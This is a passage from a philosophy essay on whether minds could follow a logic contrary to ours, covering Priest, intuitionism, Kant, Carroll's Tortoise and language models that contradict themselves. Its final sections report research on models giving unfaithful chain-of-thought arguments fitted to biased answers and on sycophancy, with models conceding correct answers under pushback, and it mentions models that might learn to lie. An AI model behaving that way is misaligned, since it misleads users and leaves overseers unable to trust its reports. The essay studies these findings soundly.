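Lewis gives another reason to think that Priest and his opponents mean the same thing by "not". Both sides can accept that "not P" is true if P is false, and false if P is true. Lewis says that no classical logician could call these rules mistaken, only long-winded. The two sides still disagree about whether any statement is both true and false, but that seems to be a disagreement about the liar sentence rather than about the meaning of "not". A classical logician could answer that "false" just means "not true", so Priest has changed the meaning of "false", and Quine's charge would then apply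 to that word instead.

Priest replies that even if the two sides mean different things by "not", it doesn't follow that he is the one who has changed the subject. People used the word for centuries before anyone wrote down classical logic, and a classical logician can't show that the classical rules describe that use correctly just by saying so. This seems right, though ordinary use gives Quine some support, since people who hear that a shop is not open take this to settle whether it is open. But they learned the word from cases like shops, and their habits may not determine what to say about the liar paradox.

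Perhaps there is no exact answer. Hjortland reports that Putnam doubted whether our notion of a change in meaning is precise enough for such cases, and that Stewart Shapiro thinks the answer varies with our interests. Hjortland argues that logicians can mean different things and still genuinely disagree. Similarly, two officials may define "adult" differently, one starting at 16 and the other at 18, and still disagree about which definition the law should use.

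Quine also said in 1951 that no statement is immune to revision, not even the law of excluded middle. Critics have found this hard to reconcile with his later charge that the deviant logician changes the subject, since nobody can revise a law by talking about something else. Bryant argues that the conflict is only apparent. One way to reconcile the two claims is to allow that a good theory may lead us to change our words as well as our beliefs. In that case, the charge would not show that the deviant logician was wrong to change the subject.

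Priest is therefore a difficult case for anyone who thinks all thinkers obey classical logic. He notices mistakes in proofs, including his own, so he passes Taschek's test for being a thinker. In 1997 he published a short story about a box that is both empty and not empty, and readers can follow the plot without concluding that everything happens in the story. If our logic is classical, and if Priest means what we mean by "not", then he thinks by a contrary law. On the strict constitutive view, he has no such thoughts about the liar paradox and only seems to himself to have them. That is possible, but a theory of thinking should not require us to say this about a colleague who can explain his reasons.

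### Waiting for a proof

Intuitionists depart from classical logic in another way. They think that a mathematical statement is true only if we can prove it, and that proving "P or Q" requires proving one of the two. Take the statement that a million sevens appear in a row somewhere in the decimal expansion of pi. A classical mathematician says that either they do or they don't, which is an instance of the law of excluded middle, but an intuitionist won't say this without a proof of one or the other. She accepts excluded middle for statements about the first thousand digits, because anyone can check them, but not for all statements.

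Hanna, in *Logic, Morality, and Politics*, describes intuitionist logic as one in which some sentences are neither true nor false. But an intuitionist cannot consistently say this of any particular statement. If "P or not P" were false, P could not be true, since that would make "P or not P" true. So "not P" would hold, but that would also make "P or not P" true, which is a contradiction. Intuitionists accept this proof and conclude that "P or not P" is never false. They do not conclude that it is always true, because they reject the general rule that we may infer P from "not not P".

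So the intuitionist accepts no law that contradicts ours. She also keeps explosion, which Priest rejects, while he keeps excluded middle, so each could regard the other as more radical.

### What Kant thought Aristotle had finished

In the preface to the 1787 edition of the *Critique*, Kant says that logic has not had to take a step backwards since Aristotle, or been able to take one forwards, and so seems to be "finished and complete". Less than a century later, Frege published a far more powerful logic.

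If all horses are animals, then every horse's head is an animal's head. This inference is valid, but Aristotle's logic cannot show why, because the validity depends on the relation between a head and its owner. Frege's logic handles relations easily. In his commentary on Kant, *The Limits of Sense and Reason*, Hanna says it would be "outrageously false" to claim that logic is nothing but Aristotle's logic. He argues that Kant never meant this and wanted only to identify the essential core of all logic. But Hanna also reconstructs Kant's logic as a version of monadic logic, which deals with properties of single things and leaves out relations. On that reconstruction, Kant's logic cannot show why the inference about horses is valid either.

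Vollet (2025), in *Kant, Anti-Exceptionalism, and the Phenomenology of Scientific Reasoning*, defends Kant differently. He says that Kant thought Aristotle's logic was complete only within a limited domain, and that Kant's transcendental logic anticipates modern alternatives to classical logic. Kant did think that general logic does not cover how we know objects. But this defense does not help with the inference about the horse's head. The same form of inference works for a cart's wheels or a book's author, so it belongs to the domain that Kant said was complete.

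The new inferences barely weaken Kant's claim about other minds. If every thinker is subject to Aristotle's rules, every thinker may also be subject to some rules that Aristotle missed, and may follow them without being able to state them.

It would be worse for Kant if logicians had rejected one of his rules, and in a sense they have. In traditional logic, "All trespassers will be fined" implies that some trespassers will be fined. In modern logic it does not, because the sentence can be true even if nobody trespasses. But we can recover the old inference by adding the premise that there are some trespassers. Quine's diagnosis fits this case well, since traditional and modern logicians use "all" differently and have nothing left to dispute once they notice this.

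The dispute over excluded middle is harder to explain away, and it leaves Kant with a problem about knowledge. For centuries, careful thinkers mistook an incomplete logic for a finished one, so we too could be wrong when we feel confident that some rule belongs to all thinking. If Kant replied that every thinker must obey the laws of logic, whatever they turn out to be, we could not use his claim to show that any particular being was not a thinker, because we would first have to know what those laws were.

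### A core that every logic shares

Someone who still thinks that all minds share a logic can fall back on whatever the rival logics have in common.

| Rule | Classical | Intuitionist | Priest | Belnap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "P or not P" always holds | yes | no | yes | no |
| From "P" and "not P", infer Q | yes | yes | no | no |
| From "P or Q" and "not P", infer Q | yes | yes | no | no |
| From "not not P", infer P | yes | no | yes | yes |
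| From "P and Q", infer P | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| From P, infer "P or Q" | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only the last two rules appear in every column, and logicians have designed systems that drop those too. If the core includes only rules that no logician has ever dropped, it may contain almost nothing.

Hanna has a better way to identify the core. He says there is a universal "protologic" that we use to construct every logic, including those that reject classical laws. It contains the minimal principle of contradiction and whatever that principle presupposes. Inventing new logics need not make the core smaller, because whoever invents one has to state its rules, apply them to cases and notice when a supposed proof breaks them.

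Belnap's tables do not support Hanna's further claim that every logical system preserves the minimal principle. If the sources have both affirmed and denied every basic statement in the computer's records, the tables also give the value "both" to every statement built from these with "not", "and" and "or", and nothing in the logic forbids this. Priest's logic allows the same assignment. Priest accepts the minimal principle, but his rules for "not", "and" and "or" do not guarantee it. The principle is a commitment of the people who construct and use these logics, which fits Hanna's claim about construction better than his claim about the systems.

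Hanna thinks the protologic is innate in all actual and possible rational human animals. Even if he is right, his claim doesn't cover non-human minds. To extend it to them, he would need to show that nobody could construct a logic without the protologic, and all his examples are logics that humans constructed. Most of their inventors also relied on much more than the minimal principle. When they filled in a table like Belnap's, they assumed that an entry of "both" was not also an entry of "neither".

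The minimal principle is also far too weak to reason with, since it allows a contradiction about any particular box. Adding the rest of Belnap's logic helps, but it still doesn't support some ordinary inferences. A detective using it who knows that the butler or the gardener did it, and then proves that the butler did not, cannot conclude that the gardener did. *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (2022) notes that Belnap's logic also has no statements that are true whatever values their parts have, and that it lacks modus ponens if "if P then Q" means "not P or Q".

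Priest allows the detective to use disjunctive syllogism as long as contradictions are unlikely in her line of work. This is sensible, but she can't make the inference valid by adding a premise that there is no contradiction. Suppose she adds, "It is not the case that the butler both did it and did not do it." If "the butler did it" is both true and false, so is the new premise. All her premises are then true, though also false, and "the gardener did it" may be only false.

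In another of the new essays that Omori and Wansing collect, the philosopher Jc Beall argues that Belnap's logic is nevertheless the one true logic. For Beall, logic contains only what holds in every subject, and each subject can add its own rules. Mathematicians may add that no mathematical statement is both true and false, and detectives may add the same rule for statements about murders. But such a rule is useful only if it excludes something, and the failure of the detective's extra premise shows that a sentence with "not" in it may not be enough to do that.

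She needs to reject the statement that the butler did it. Priest can accept this, because he too holds that nobody accepts and rejects the same statement at once. This principle is a more promising core than the minimal principle of contradiction. It applies to each statement separately, and it explains how a thinker can rule anything out. It would also give Kant some of what he wanted, since a being whose acceptance of a statement excluded nothing would hardly have made a judgment. But it allows the people with the sacred box to accept both that the box is empty and that it is not, as long as they reject neither statement.

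## Possible minds that lack our rules of inference

Priest avoids disjunctive syllogism where he suspects a contradiction, but he knows how to use it. Another mind might never make such inferences. Lewis Carroll, the Oxford mathematician who wrote the *Alice* books, imagined something like this in his short 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*. According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to the dialogue, nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers now treat it as a classic.

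### The Tortoise and the notebook

Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise asks him to write down two premises and a conclusion, taken from Euclid's first proof. In simpler words, they are:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

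Achilles and the Tortoise agree that a reader of Euclid will grant that the conclusion Z follows from the premises A and B. The Tortoise then asks Achilles to treat it as a reader who accepts A and B but does not yet accept C, "If A and B are true, Z must be true." Achilles has to force the Tortoise, by logic, to accept Z.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept C, and it does so once he has written C down, but it does not accept Z. Achilles objects that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise points out that this is another conditional, has him write it down as D, and accepts it too, but still does not accept Z. Achilles says that logic will now take the Tortoise by the throat, so the Tortoise has him write down E, which says that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator passes by some months later, they have reached a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise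 expects several million more.

The Tortoise accepts every premise that Achilles offers. Achilles's mistake is to offer premises when the Tortoise needs to make an inference. The argument from A and B to Z was already valid, so adding C, the premise that Z is true if A and B are, only made the argument longer, and somebody still had to draw the conclusion. Similarly, a cook with flour, eggs and a recipe still has to bake the cake, and a second sheet telling her to follow the recipe won't help. To have a rule of inference, a thinker must be ready to infer by it, and believing that the rule is correct is not enough.

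The Tortoise is not a logical alien, because it never denies Z, and it reasons well about things other than the triangle. When Achilles tells it what logic requires, it replies that "Whatever Logic is good enough to tell me is worth writing down", and concludes that Achilles should write this requirement down. This inference moves from a general statement to a particular case, much like the one it refuses to make about the triangle. We can make sense of the Tortoise as a character partly because it can draw such inferences, though it seems unable to.

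### Telling someone a rule

In 1974, the American philosopher Saul Kripke used Carroll's lesson against Quine, who held that we can revise logic much as we revise a scientific theory. Kripke imagined a man without universal instantiation, the rule that lets us infer from "All ravens are black" that a particular raven is black. The man believes that all ravens are black, because Kripke has told him so, but he draws no conclusion about a raven locked in a dark room. Kripke then tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. He believes this too, but still doesn't see that he must accept that the raven is black.

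*The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* (Fairbank and Hlobil, 2025) explains why telling someone who lacks the rule of universal instantiation that every universal statement implies its instances does not help him. To apply this principle to "All ravens are black", he would have to reason that every universal statement implies its instances, that "All ravens are black" is a universal statement, and that it therefore implies its instances. This reasoning is itself a case of universal instantiation. Kripke concludes that "telling him that it was true would do him no good" (quoted in Boghossian and Wright, 2024, *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*).

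Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, named this the adoption problem in her 2015 dissertation. In her sense, people adopt a rule when they begin to infer by it because they have accepted a statement of it. Only people who can already infer by a basic rule could adopt it, and they have no need to. A pill or a blow to the head might give Kripke's man the rule, but that would not count as adopting it.

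The problem affects only a few rules. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) consider somebody who has never inferred from "This paper is white" that something is white. If we tell her that whenever a description fits a particular thing, it fits something, she can apply this to the paper. To do so she needs modus ponens and a limited ability to apply a general pattern to a case, but not the rule she is learning. They also point out that most real proposals to change logic would drop a rule. An intuitionist who gives up excluded middle, for example, does not have to acquire a new kind of inference.

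Boghossian and Wright doubt that following a rule always involves inferring from a statement of it. A tennis player who decides to run to the net after each first serve can do so without working out each time what her decision requires. Perhaps Kripke's man could act on his new principle just as directly.

They think a different problem remains. Suppose the man, whom Padró calls Harry, partly understands "all". He can look over a tray and report that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but he isn't ready to infer anything about a particular biscuit from a general statement. Any statement of universal instantiation must itself use "all" or an equivalent. If Harry understands the word there as he does elsewhere, he learns nothing he can apply to a raven. If he does see how to apply it, his understanding of "all" already included the rule.

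Two replies treat inference as a skill. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, suggest that a coach could train Harry by telling him what to infer in case after case until he could do it alone. Nava (2025), in *Adopting an Inference Rule*, compares him to a beginner at chess who at first uses other rules of inference to work out each knight move from a statement of the rule, and after enough practice just sees where the knight can go. Nava thinks people could adopt even universal instantiation this way, as long as they started with a restricted version of it. For example, a man who could apply general statements about sentences, but not about ravens, could work out what "All ravens are black" implies.

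These replies make it plausible that a thinker can extend a basic rule or acquire one through training. But Nava's learner needs some version of the rule from the start, and the coach doesn't rely on Harry accepting a statement of the rule. If a machine lacked any such ability, its designers would have to train or rebuild it, because they could not give it the ability by argument.

### A rule that cannot be taught from a book

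Finn argues in *Limiting logical pluralism* (2019) that the adoption problem reveals a core that rival logics share. Every rule of inference is general and conditional, since it lets you draw a conclusion of a certain form whenever you have premises of a certain form. Applying any rule therefore requires something like universal instantiation and modus ponens. Priest's followers reject modus ponens for one kind of "if", but when they check a proof, they still reason that their rule allows steps of a certain form and that this step has that form, so it is allowed. This core is more useful than Putnam's minimal principle of contradiction because people can reason with it.

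The adoption problem also affects some logical aliens. Suppose certain beings infer from "All ravens are black" that a given raven is not black, and treat every other general statement the same way. A teacher writes their rule on the board: "All general statements rule out their instances." A pupil who applies the rule to this sentence will infer that "All ravens are black" does *not* rule out its instances, and so will learn to stop following the rule.

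So the beings could not teach their rule by stating it, or correct one another by citing it, unless they reasoned about rules as we do. They could still share a habit and disapprove of anyone who departed from it. The difficulty also doesn't arise for a contrary rule that covers only one subject. The people with the sacred box can teach their children that the box is both empty and not empty, and use ordinary logic to apply this doctrine.

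### The little grey man

In *Created Already In Motion* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, applies the lesson of Carroll's Tortoise to building a mind. He says that the Tortoise's mind lacks a "dynamic", a process that actually adds Q to its beliefs when it already believes P and "if P then Q". A rock lacks this process too, and nobody can give it one by presenting it with premises. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind must be "created already in motion", with such a process built in.

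In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky claims that for every argument, however convincing we find it, some possible mind would not accept it. One of his reasons is the number of possible minds. Any claim about all the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer has about two to the power of a trillion chances to be false, because one exception would make it false.

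If the claim that every mind must share our logic follows from what a mind is, the number of possible minds is not evidence against it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can tell correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and this holds even though there are infinitely many programs. Kant thought that a thinker must share our laws of thought, so considering more possible minds does not make an exception more likely unless we already have reason to think he was wrong.

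Yudkowsky's other reason is that a mind's agreement has physical causes, so in his view, whether an argument compels a mind to agree depends on how that mind is built, not on the argument itself. In his example, a mind accepts a persuasive argument, and a transistor inside it shows this by putting out +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical system with a trapdoor under the transistor. At the crucial moment, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, which indicates disagreement, and no argument could stop him.

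Such a system could certainly exist, but whether it disagrees with the argument depends on the rest of its behaviour. If it goes on to plan and speak as though it had accepted the argument, the little grey man has only broken an indicator, as if he had jammed a car's fuel gauge at empty. If the change spreads to everything the system does, then perhaps it has failed to accept the argument. But that is a single failure, and a tired human could fail in the same way.

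Yudkowsky claims that for any argument, some possible mind would resist it. This is probably true, and it refutes anyone who hopes for an argument that no mind could resist. But it doesn't follow that some mind could resist every argument. For every dish on a long menu, there may be a healthy person who refuses to eat it, but no healthy person refuses all food. A defender of the milder constitutive view, which allows thinkers to make mistakes, can therefore accept Yudkowsky's claim.

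In another of Yudkowsky's examples, two minds reason by the same rules but reach different conclusions because they started with different beliefs. Both watch someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, and both follow Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. One puts the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7, and the other at 2/7. The first might reason as if it had already seen one red ball and one white before the draws, which makes five red out of seven. The second might reason as if it had already seen two red and fourteen white, which makes six red out of twenty-one, or 2/7.

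Yudkowsky says that if we removed all of a mind's assumptions and ways of processing them, we would be left with a rock, not the perfectly open-minded philosopher some people imagine. He and Kant therefore agree that a mind needs some rules, but they differ over whether it needs any particular ones.

### A program that denies every conclusion

A programmer could add one line to an ordinary theorem prover so that it printed the negation of every conclusion it derived. Given "If it rains, the match is off" and "It is raining", it would print "The match is not off." To use this program as a counterexample to Kant, someone would have to show that it is a mind and that it believes what it prints.

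A program that inserts "not" into every conclusion it derives still appears to use modus ponens, since it has to derive "The match is off" by that rule before it can print "The match is not off". An interpreter who followed Davidson's principle of charity would notice the insertions and might translate the program's "not" as "therefore".

The programmer could answer by making the program use its printed statements as premises. But every statement follows from itself, so given the premise that it was raining, the program would have to print that it was not raining, and then negate that too. It would never keep a premise long enough to have a view on whether it was raining.

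A program that follows a contrary rule for only some inferences would be a better candidate. Suppose it controls a robot and reverses modus ponens whenever it reasons about bridges. It learns that the bridge is down, and that if the bridge is down the robot cannot cross. It concludes that the robot can cross, and drives it into the river. Such accidents are a good reason to expect few of these machines to last long, but they don't show that the robot wasn't thinking, because a mind that survives only briefly is still a mind.

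We would have some reason to call the robot a thinker with one contrary rule if it planned its other journeys sensibly, answered questions about the river and defended its conclusion about the bridge. Kant argues at A346/B404 that I can represent a thinker only by transferring my own self-consciousness to it. I can transfer nothing to the program that denies everything, but I can transfer a great deal to the robot and treat its conclusion about the bridge as an exception, so Kant's argument does not clearly exclude the robot.

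### Which systems belong on the map

Defenders of a shared logic need a test for whether something is a mind that doesn't mention logic. If they called something a mind only when it used modus ponens, they would win the argument by definition. One possible test is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which the computer scientist Murray Shanahan adopts in his essay *Conscious exotica* (2016). On this definition, intelligence "measures an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

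Shanahan writes about what the philosopher Aaron Sloman, in 1984, called the space of possible minds. It includes chimpanzees, crows and octopuses, as well as creatures that may have evolved on other planets, creatures that might have evolved here but did not, and artificial intelligence. Shanahan sorts them by how human-like they are and by their capacity for consciousness. We can't tell from either measure which rules of inference a being follows. An octopus is very unlike us, but if it sees a crab go into one of two jars and finds that jar empty, it may well try the other.

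Yudkowsky counts anything we could specify with enough ones and zeros as a possible mind, while Sloman and Shanahan start from things we have some reason to call minds. The program that denies everything is among Yudkowsky's trillion-bit specifications. By Legg and Hutter's definition it has almost no intelligence, because it cannot retain a fact long enough to use it. A machine that scored highly on their measure would have to treat one state of affairs as excluding another. It would not necessarily need to make judgments or arguments, though, so it might not be a thinker in Kant's sense.

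In *Posthuman Life* (2014), David Roden argues that our artificial descendants might become so different from us that we could not interpret them. He does not think philosophers can work out in advance what such beings would have to be like. In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), Reza Negarestani draws on Kant and Hegel to argue that general intelligence requires taking part in a shared practice of giving reasons and answering for them, as well as skill at solving problems.

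Roden is right that we might be unable to interpret some beings that think, just as Nagel's nine-year-olds would be unable to interpret a physicist. But such beings would be no better an example of logical aliens than the speakers of an untranslatable language.

Negarestani's view leaves open who has to share the norms. A society of machines might correct one another by standards we couldn't recognise. If they did this by stating general rules and applying them to cases, they would need something like universal instantiation, and to that extent they would reason as we do. Roden could reply that they might not need stated rules, and might adjust one another's behaviour directly, as a mechanic adjusts an engine. Negarestani would probably deny that this was reasoning. How convincing each view is depends on whether the machines argue with each other, which would favour Negarestani's.

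### Strange goals

In 2008 Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with morality, and he was arguing against people who expected any sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence to discover the right moral principles for itself. Writers now discuss a related claim, the orthogonality thesis, that a system could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal.

*Created Already In Motion* describes a hypothetical mind that believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling the child off is "fuzzle" (a made-up word), and that there is a toddler on the tracks. It uses modus ponens to conclude that pulling the child off is fuzzle. But it does nothing unless its makers have also built it to do what it considers fuzzle. This mind would horrify us, even though it uses the same logic we do.

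A mind with strange goals usually needs ordinary logic to pursue them. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make as many drawing pins as possible. It must be able to infer that production will stop if the steel runs out, and that melting down a bridge would provide more. The better it is at achieving its goal, the more of our rules it is likely to follow. So the orthogonality thesis does not support the idea of a contrary logic. One can accept Kant's claim about the laws of thought and still think that minds may want anything, although Kant himself believed that the moral law binds every rational being.

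The difference matters to anyone who has to argue with such a machine. It might not be swayed by the interests of the people who use the bridge. But if an engineer pointed out that its own lorries use the bridge to deliver the steel, the machine would have a reason to leave the bridge standing.

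## Language models that contradict themselves

A language model may answer that a museum is open on Mondays and, a few questions later, that it is closed on Mondays. Most people would call this a mistake. A sceptic would reply that the model has no thoughts about museums, and so cannot be mistaken about them. Someone struck by how strange these systems are might suspect that they reason by a logic that allows both answers. Philosophers described Frege's imagined beings in much the same three ways, but anyone can question a language model, which was not possible with those beings.

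Some apparent contradictions between a model's answers are due to chance. A model computes a probability for every word that might come next, and a program usually picks among these words partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers in two conversations, neither of which need contain any record of the other. If two museum receptionists who have never met give different opening days, the museum is giving out inconsistent information, but neither receptionist has contradicted herself. The more interesting contradictions occur within one conversation, or when a model reliably gives conflicting answers to two questions.

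### A computer with 138 beliefs

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the American philosopher Christopher Cherniak asked how many beliefs an ideal computer could check for consistency with a truth table. A truth table has one row for each possible combination of true and false among a set of basic statements. "It is raining" and "the match is on" need four rows, because each could be true or false whatever the other is. Beliefs built from these statements are consistent if they are all true in at least one row. Every further independent statement doubles the number of rows, so ten statements need 1,024 rows, and 138 need 2 to the power of 138, or about 35 followed by 40 zeros.

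Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even after running for twenty billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it would not have finished.

Truth tables are slow, and modern programs often handle thousands of statements by skipping rows that cannot matter. But checking consistency belongs to a class of problems, called NP-complete, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* adds that the task gets harder in richer logics, such as logics of what agents know about one another's knowledge.

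The example shows that a reasoner with many beliefs cannot make sure that they are all consistent. It does not show that no finite reasoner is ever fully consistent, because someone whose beliefs all happened to be true would be consistent without checking anything. But people and language models both learn from sources that disagree, so neither is likely to be this lucky. We should expect hidden inconsistencies from a reasoner with our logic and limited time, so they are not evidence that a reasoner has a different logic.

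This excuse applies only to conflicts that are hard to find. It is easy to see, without a truth table, that a museum cannot be both open and closed on the same Monday. Cherniak required a minimally rational agent to make some of the valid inferences from its beliefs, but he thought we would have to observe a given kind of creature to learn which inferences it finds easy. He even allowed for creatures that do advanced logic but cannot infer A from "A and B".

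Evnine (2001), in *The Universality of Logic*, argues that any creature able to grasp a theory must have a concept that works like "and", which lets it join two claims into one and infer either of them from the result. This is plausible, because a theory would be of little use to someone who accepted it as a whole but could not infer any of its parts. Evnine gives similar arguments for "or", "if" and "not", but he does not try to prove that every rational creature must grasp theories.

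Language models make Cherniak's creatures seem a little less fanciful. In 2024, models that could solve university mathematics exercises miscounted the letters in "strawberry". But a model that fails one easy question often gets a similar one right, which suggests that it has the ability but is unreliable. Evnine's argument excludes only creatures that lack the ability altogether.

### What the experiments found

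"All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds reasonable, but "All flowers need water, and dogs need water, so dogs are flowers" does not, although both arguments have the same invalid form. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on reasoning a content effect. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues tested for it in people and several language models of the time (*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, 2024). The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, judging syllogisms, and solving Wason's card puzzle. The researchers kept the logical form fixed and changed the subject matter so that it agreed with common beliefs, conflicted with them or consisted of nonsense words. People and models both did better when belief and logic pointed to the same answer. With syllogisms, both tended to accept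 an argument if its conclusion was believable.

Kant's comparison of error to a diagonal path fits this result quite well, since the form of the argument pushes towards one answer and its subject matter towards another. If a model instead followed a contrary law of logic that permitted the argument about roses, it should accept the argument about dogs too.

Wesley Holliday, Matthew Mandelkern and Cedegao Zhang tested 29 models on inferences with "if", "must" and "might" for *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). Such inferences can be deceptive. Suppose Bob drives Ann everywhere, so that if Ann was at the party, Bob must have been there. We don't know whether either of them went, so it is not the case that Bob must have been there. But it does not follow that Ann stayed away. Even the best models made basic mistakes with "must" and "might", and some of their judgments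 about different inferences were inconsistent. They made fewer mistakes when told to reason step by step. Philosophers still disagree about what "if" and "must" mean, so on some of these inferences a model can depart from the usual human answer without breaking a law that everyone accepts.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested a range of language models for *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), including reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. They asked "Is X bigger than Y?" in one conversation and "Is Y bigger than X?" in another. Some models regularly answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. By the researchers' measure, the rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning first.

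Explaining these contradictions does not require a logic different from ours. The researchers suggest that the models were biased towards "yes" or "no" for certain kinds of question and then produced arguments to fit those answers. A model can do this by getting a fact wrong in one conversation and reasoning validly from it, without accepting that two things can each be bigger than the other.

For *ZebraLogic* (2025), Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues tested models on 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house and keeps which pet. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, solved about 81%, while Llama 3.1 405B, a large model without reasoning training, solved about a third. Accuracy fell steeply as the number of possible arrangements grew. Cherniak's example would lead us to expect this kind of failure, since the rules were the same in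 large and small puzzles and only the amount of searching changed.

Another experiment recalls Carroll's Tortoise, which accepted every statement of a rule without being able to use it. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models failed beyond a certain number of discs, and giving them a procedure for solving the puzzle did not help much. But ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, and critics objected that the models were hitting limits on answer length. A solver who has the rule may also lose track partway through such a long sequence.

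Developers have since released much stronger models than any of these. Among the models tested in 2025, the stronger ones contradicted themselves less. If the models contradicted themselves because they followed a law contrary to ours, we would expect the stronger ones to do so more often, since they would follow that law more reliably.

### Lapses and laws

Researchers would need to find a stable pattern of reasoning to show that a model follows a law of logic contrary to ours. Suppose a model inferred from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" that the match is on. It would have to reason the same way about other subjects, in other wordings and languages, and rely on its conclusions when it made plans. It would have to use "not" and "if" as we do in other respects. It would also have to keep its conclusion after somebody pointed out the conflict, and treat our answer as the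 mistake.

Testing whether a model upholds a conclusion is hard because models often give in to users. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues questioned models' answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" An early model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of the questions. A model that abandons true answers this easily may also abandon a contradiction without recognising it as one.

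Experimenters could allow for this by objecting to consistent pairs of answers as well as contradictory ones. A model that withdrew the contradictory pairs and defended the consistent ones would behave like a thinker who passes Taschek's test, which requires the ability to recognise logical mistakes. A model that did the reverse across many subjects would be our best candidate so far for a logical alien.

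A model that is only playing a part would not count. If a user asks it to imitate a being that always draws the opposite conclusion, it has to work out the ordinary conclusion before it can reverse it, like the theorem prover that added "not" to everything it derived. None of the experiments above found a pattern that meets these conditions. The results support the view that the models make mistakes, if they have thoughts at all.

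### What it takes to have a belief

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) asks whether a language model that contradicts itself is irrational or arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of norms that apply to them. A toaster is arational, even when it burns the bread, because the norms of rationality do not apply to it. The paper's answer for a language model depends on how its developers trained it.

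They start from the idea that belief aims at truth. If I falsely believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, my belief is defective, but imagining the same thing is not defective just because it is false. A model trained only to predict text has states whose function is to capture the text, and the text contains contradictions. Even if the model built up an accurate picture of the world, the picture would only be a means of predicting text. So the model has no beliefs, and nothing requires it to be consistent.

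But developers usually train a model further by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and the raters may reward truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the model's states can then acquire the aim of being true, and so become beliefs. They assume that these states already represent the world. Since contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, a model with this training ought to be consistent. The conflicting answers about the museum could therefore be an error in a chatbot but not in the original text predictor.

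This is a sensible way to divide the cases, though the link to truth is rather loose. The paper acknowledges that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Raters also often judge one answer at a time, so a model gets little reward for making its answers agree across separate conversations. And the paper's explanation of why humans should be consistent is that we learn from a world without contradictions, but Priest would dispute that the world has none.

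They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a statement. We ask the model whether the statement is true, and add up the probabilities it gives to all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "indeed". We do the same for all the ways of dissenting. The strength of the belief is

assent ÷ (assent + dissent).

Suppose we ask whether the museum is open on Mondays, and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to assenting answers, 0.2 to dissenting ones and 0.2 to evasive ones. Leaving out the evasive answers, the strength of its belief is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. If we then ask whether the museum is *not* open on Mondays, and the model gives 0.5 to assenting answers and 0.3 to dissenting ones, the strength of that belief is 0.625. The two strengths should add up to 1, but their sum is 1.375. The model is incoherent even if it never outputs both statements. The measure works only for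 beliefs that show in a model's answers, so it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

The probabilities come from a function called softmax, which turns raw scores into numbers that add up to 1. Seo (2024), in *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments and Functional Implementation in Kant's Perspective*, argues that softmax turns a system's judgments into judgments of mere possibility, one of the forms in Kant's table. Softmax also creates a kind of exclusion between "yes" and "no", since raising the probability of one leaves less for the other. But this exclusion applies only to the possible answers to a single question. Nothing in softmax prevents a model from saying "yes, it is open" and then answering "yes" to the opposite question a minute later.

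### Words without a speaker

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's answers don't mean anything. If they are right, a model cannot contradict itself, because it never asserts anything.

Their argument begins with ambiguity. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most of us would say that she spoke falsely, although her listeners can see what the object is and could easily give her words a true meaning. Her intention therefore seems to settle what she said. Similarly, in the sentence "Sita saw Maya from a distance and she was wearing her red glasses", only the speaker's intention can settle who was wearing whose glasses. If a model with no intentions produces this sentence, there is no answer to that question.

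Hattangadi and Schoubye extend the point to words in general. Sounds and marks have meanings only through conventions, and a speaker's intentions help determine which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English, but not in Canadian English. They hold that models lack the necessary intentions, partly because of how developers train them.

Other philosophers reply that a model can borrow its meanings from the people who wrote its training text, just as we can use the name "Aristotle" without having met him. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing seldom settles which meaning an ambiguous word has. Sita could repeat somebody's remark about a bat without knowing whether they meant the animal or the club, and the meaning of "bat" in her report would depend on what that person intended, but we rarely use ambiguous words this way.

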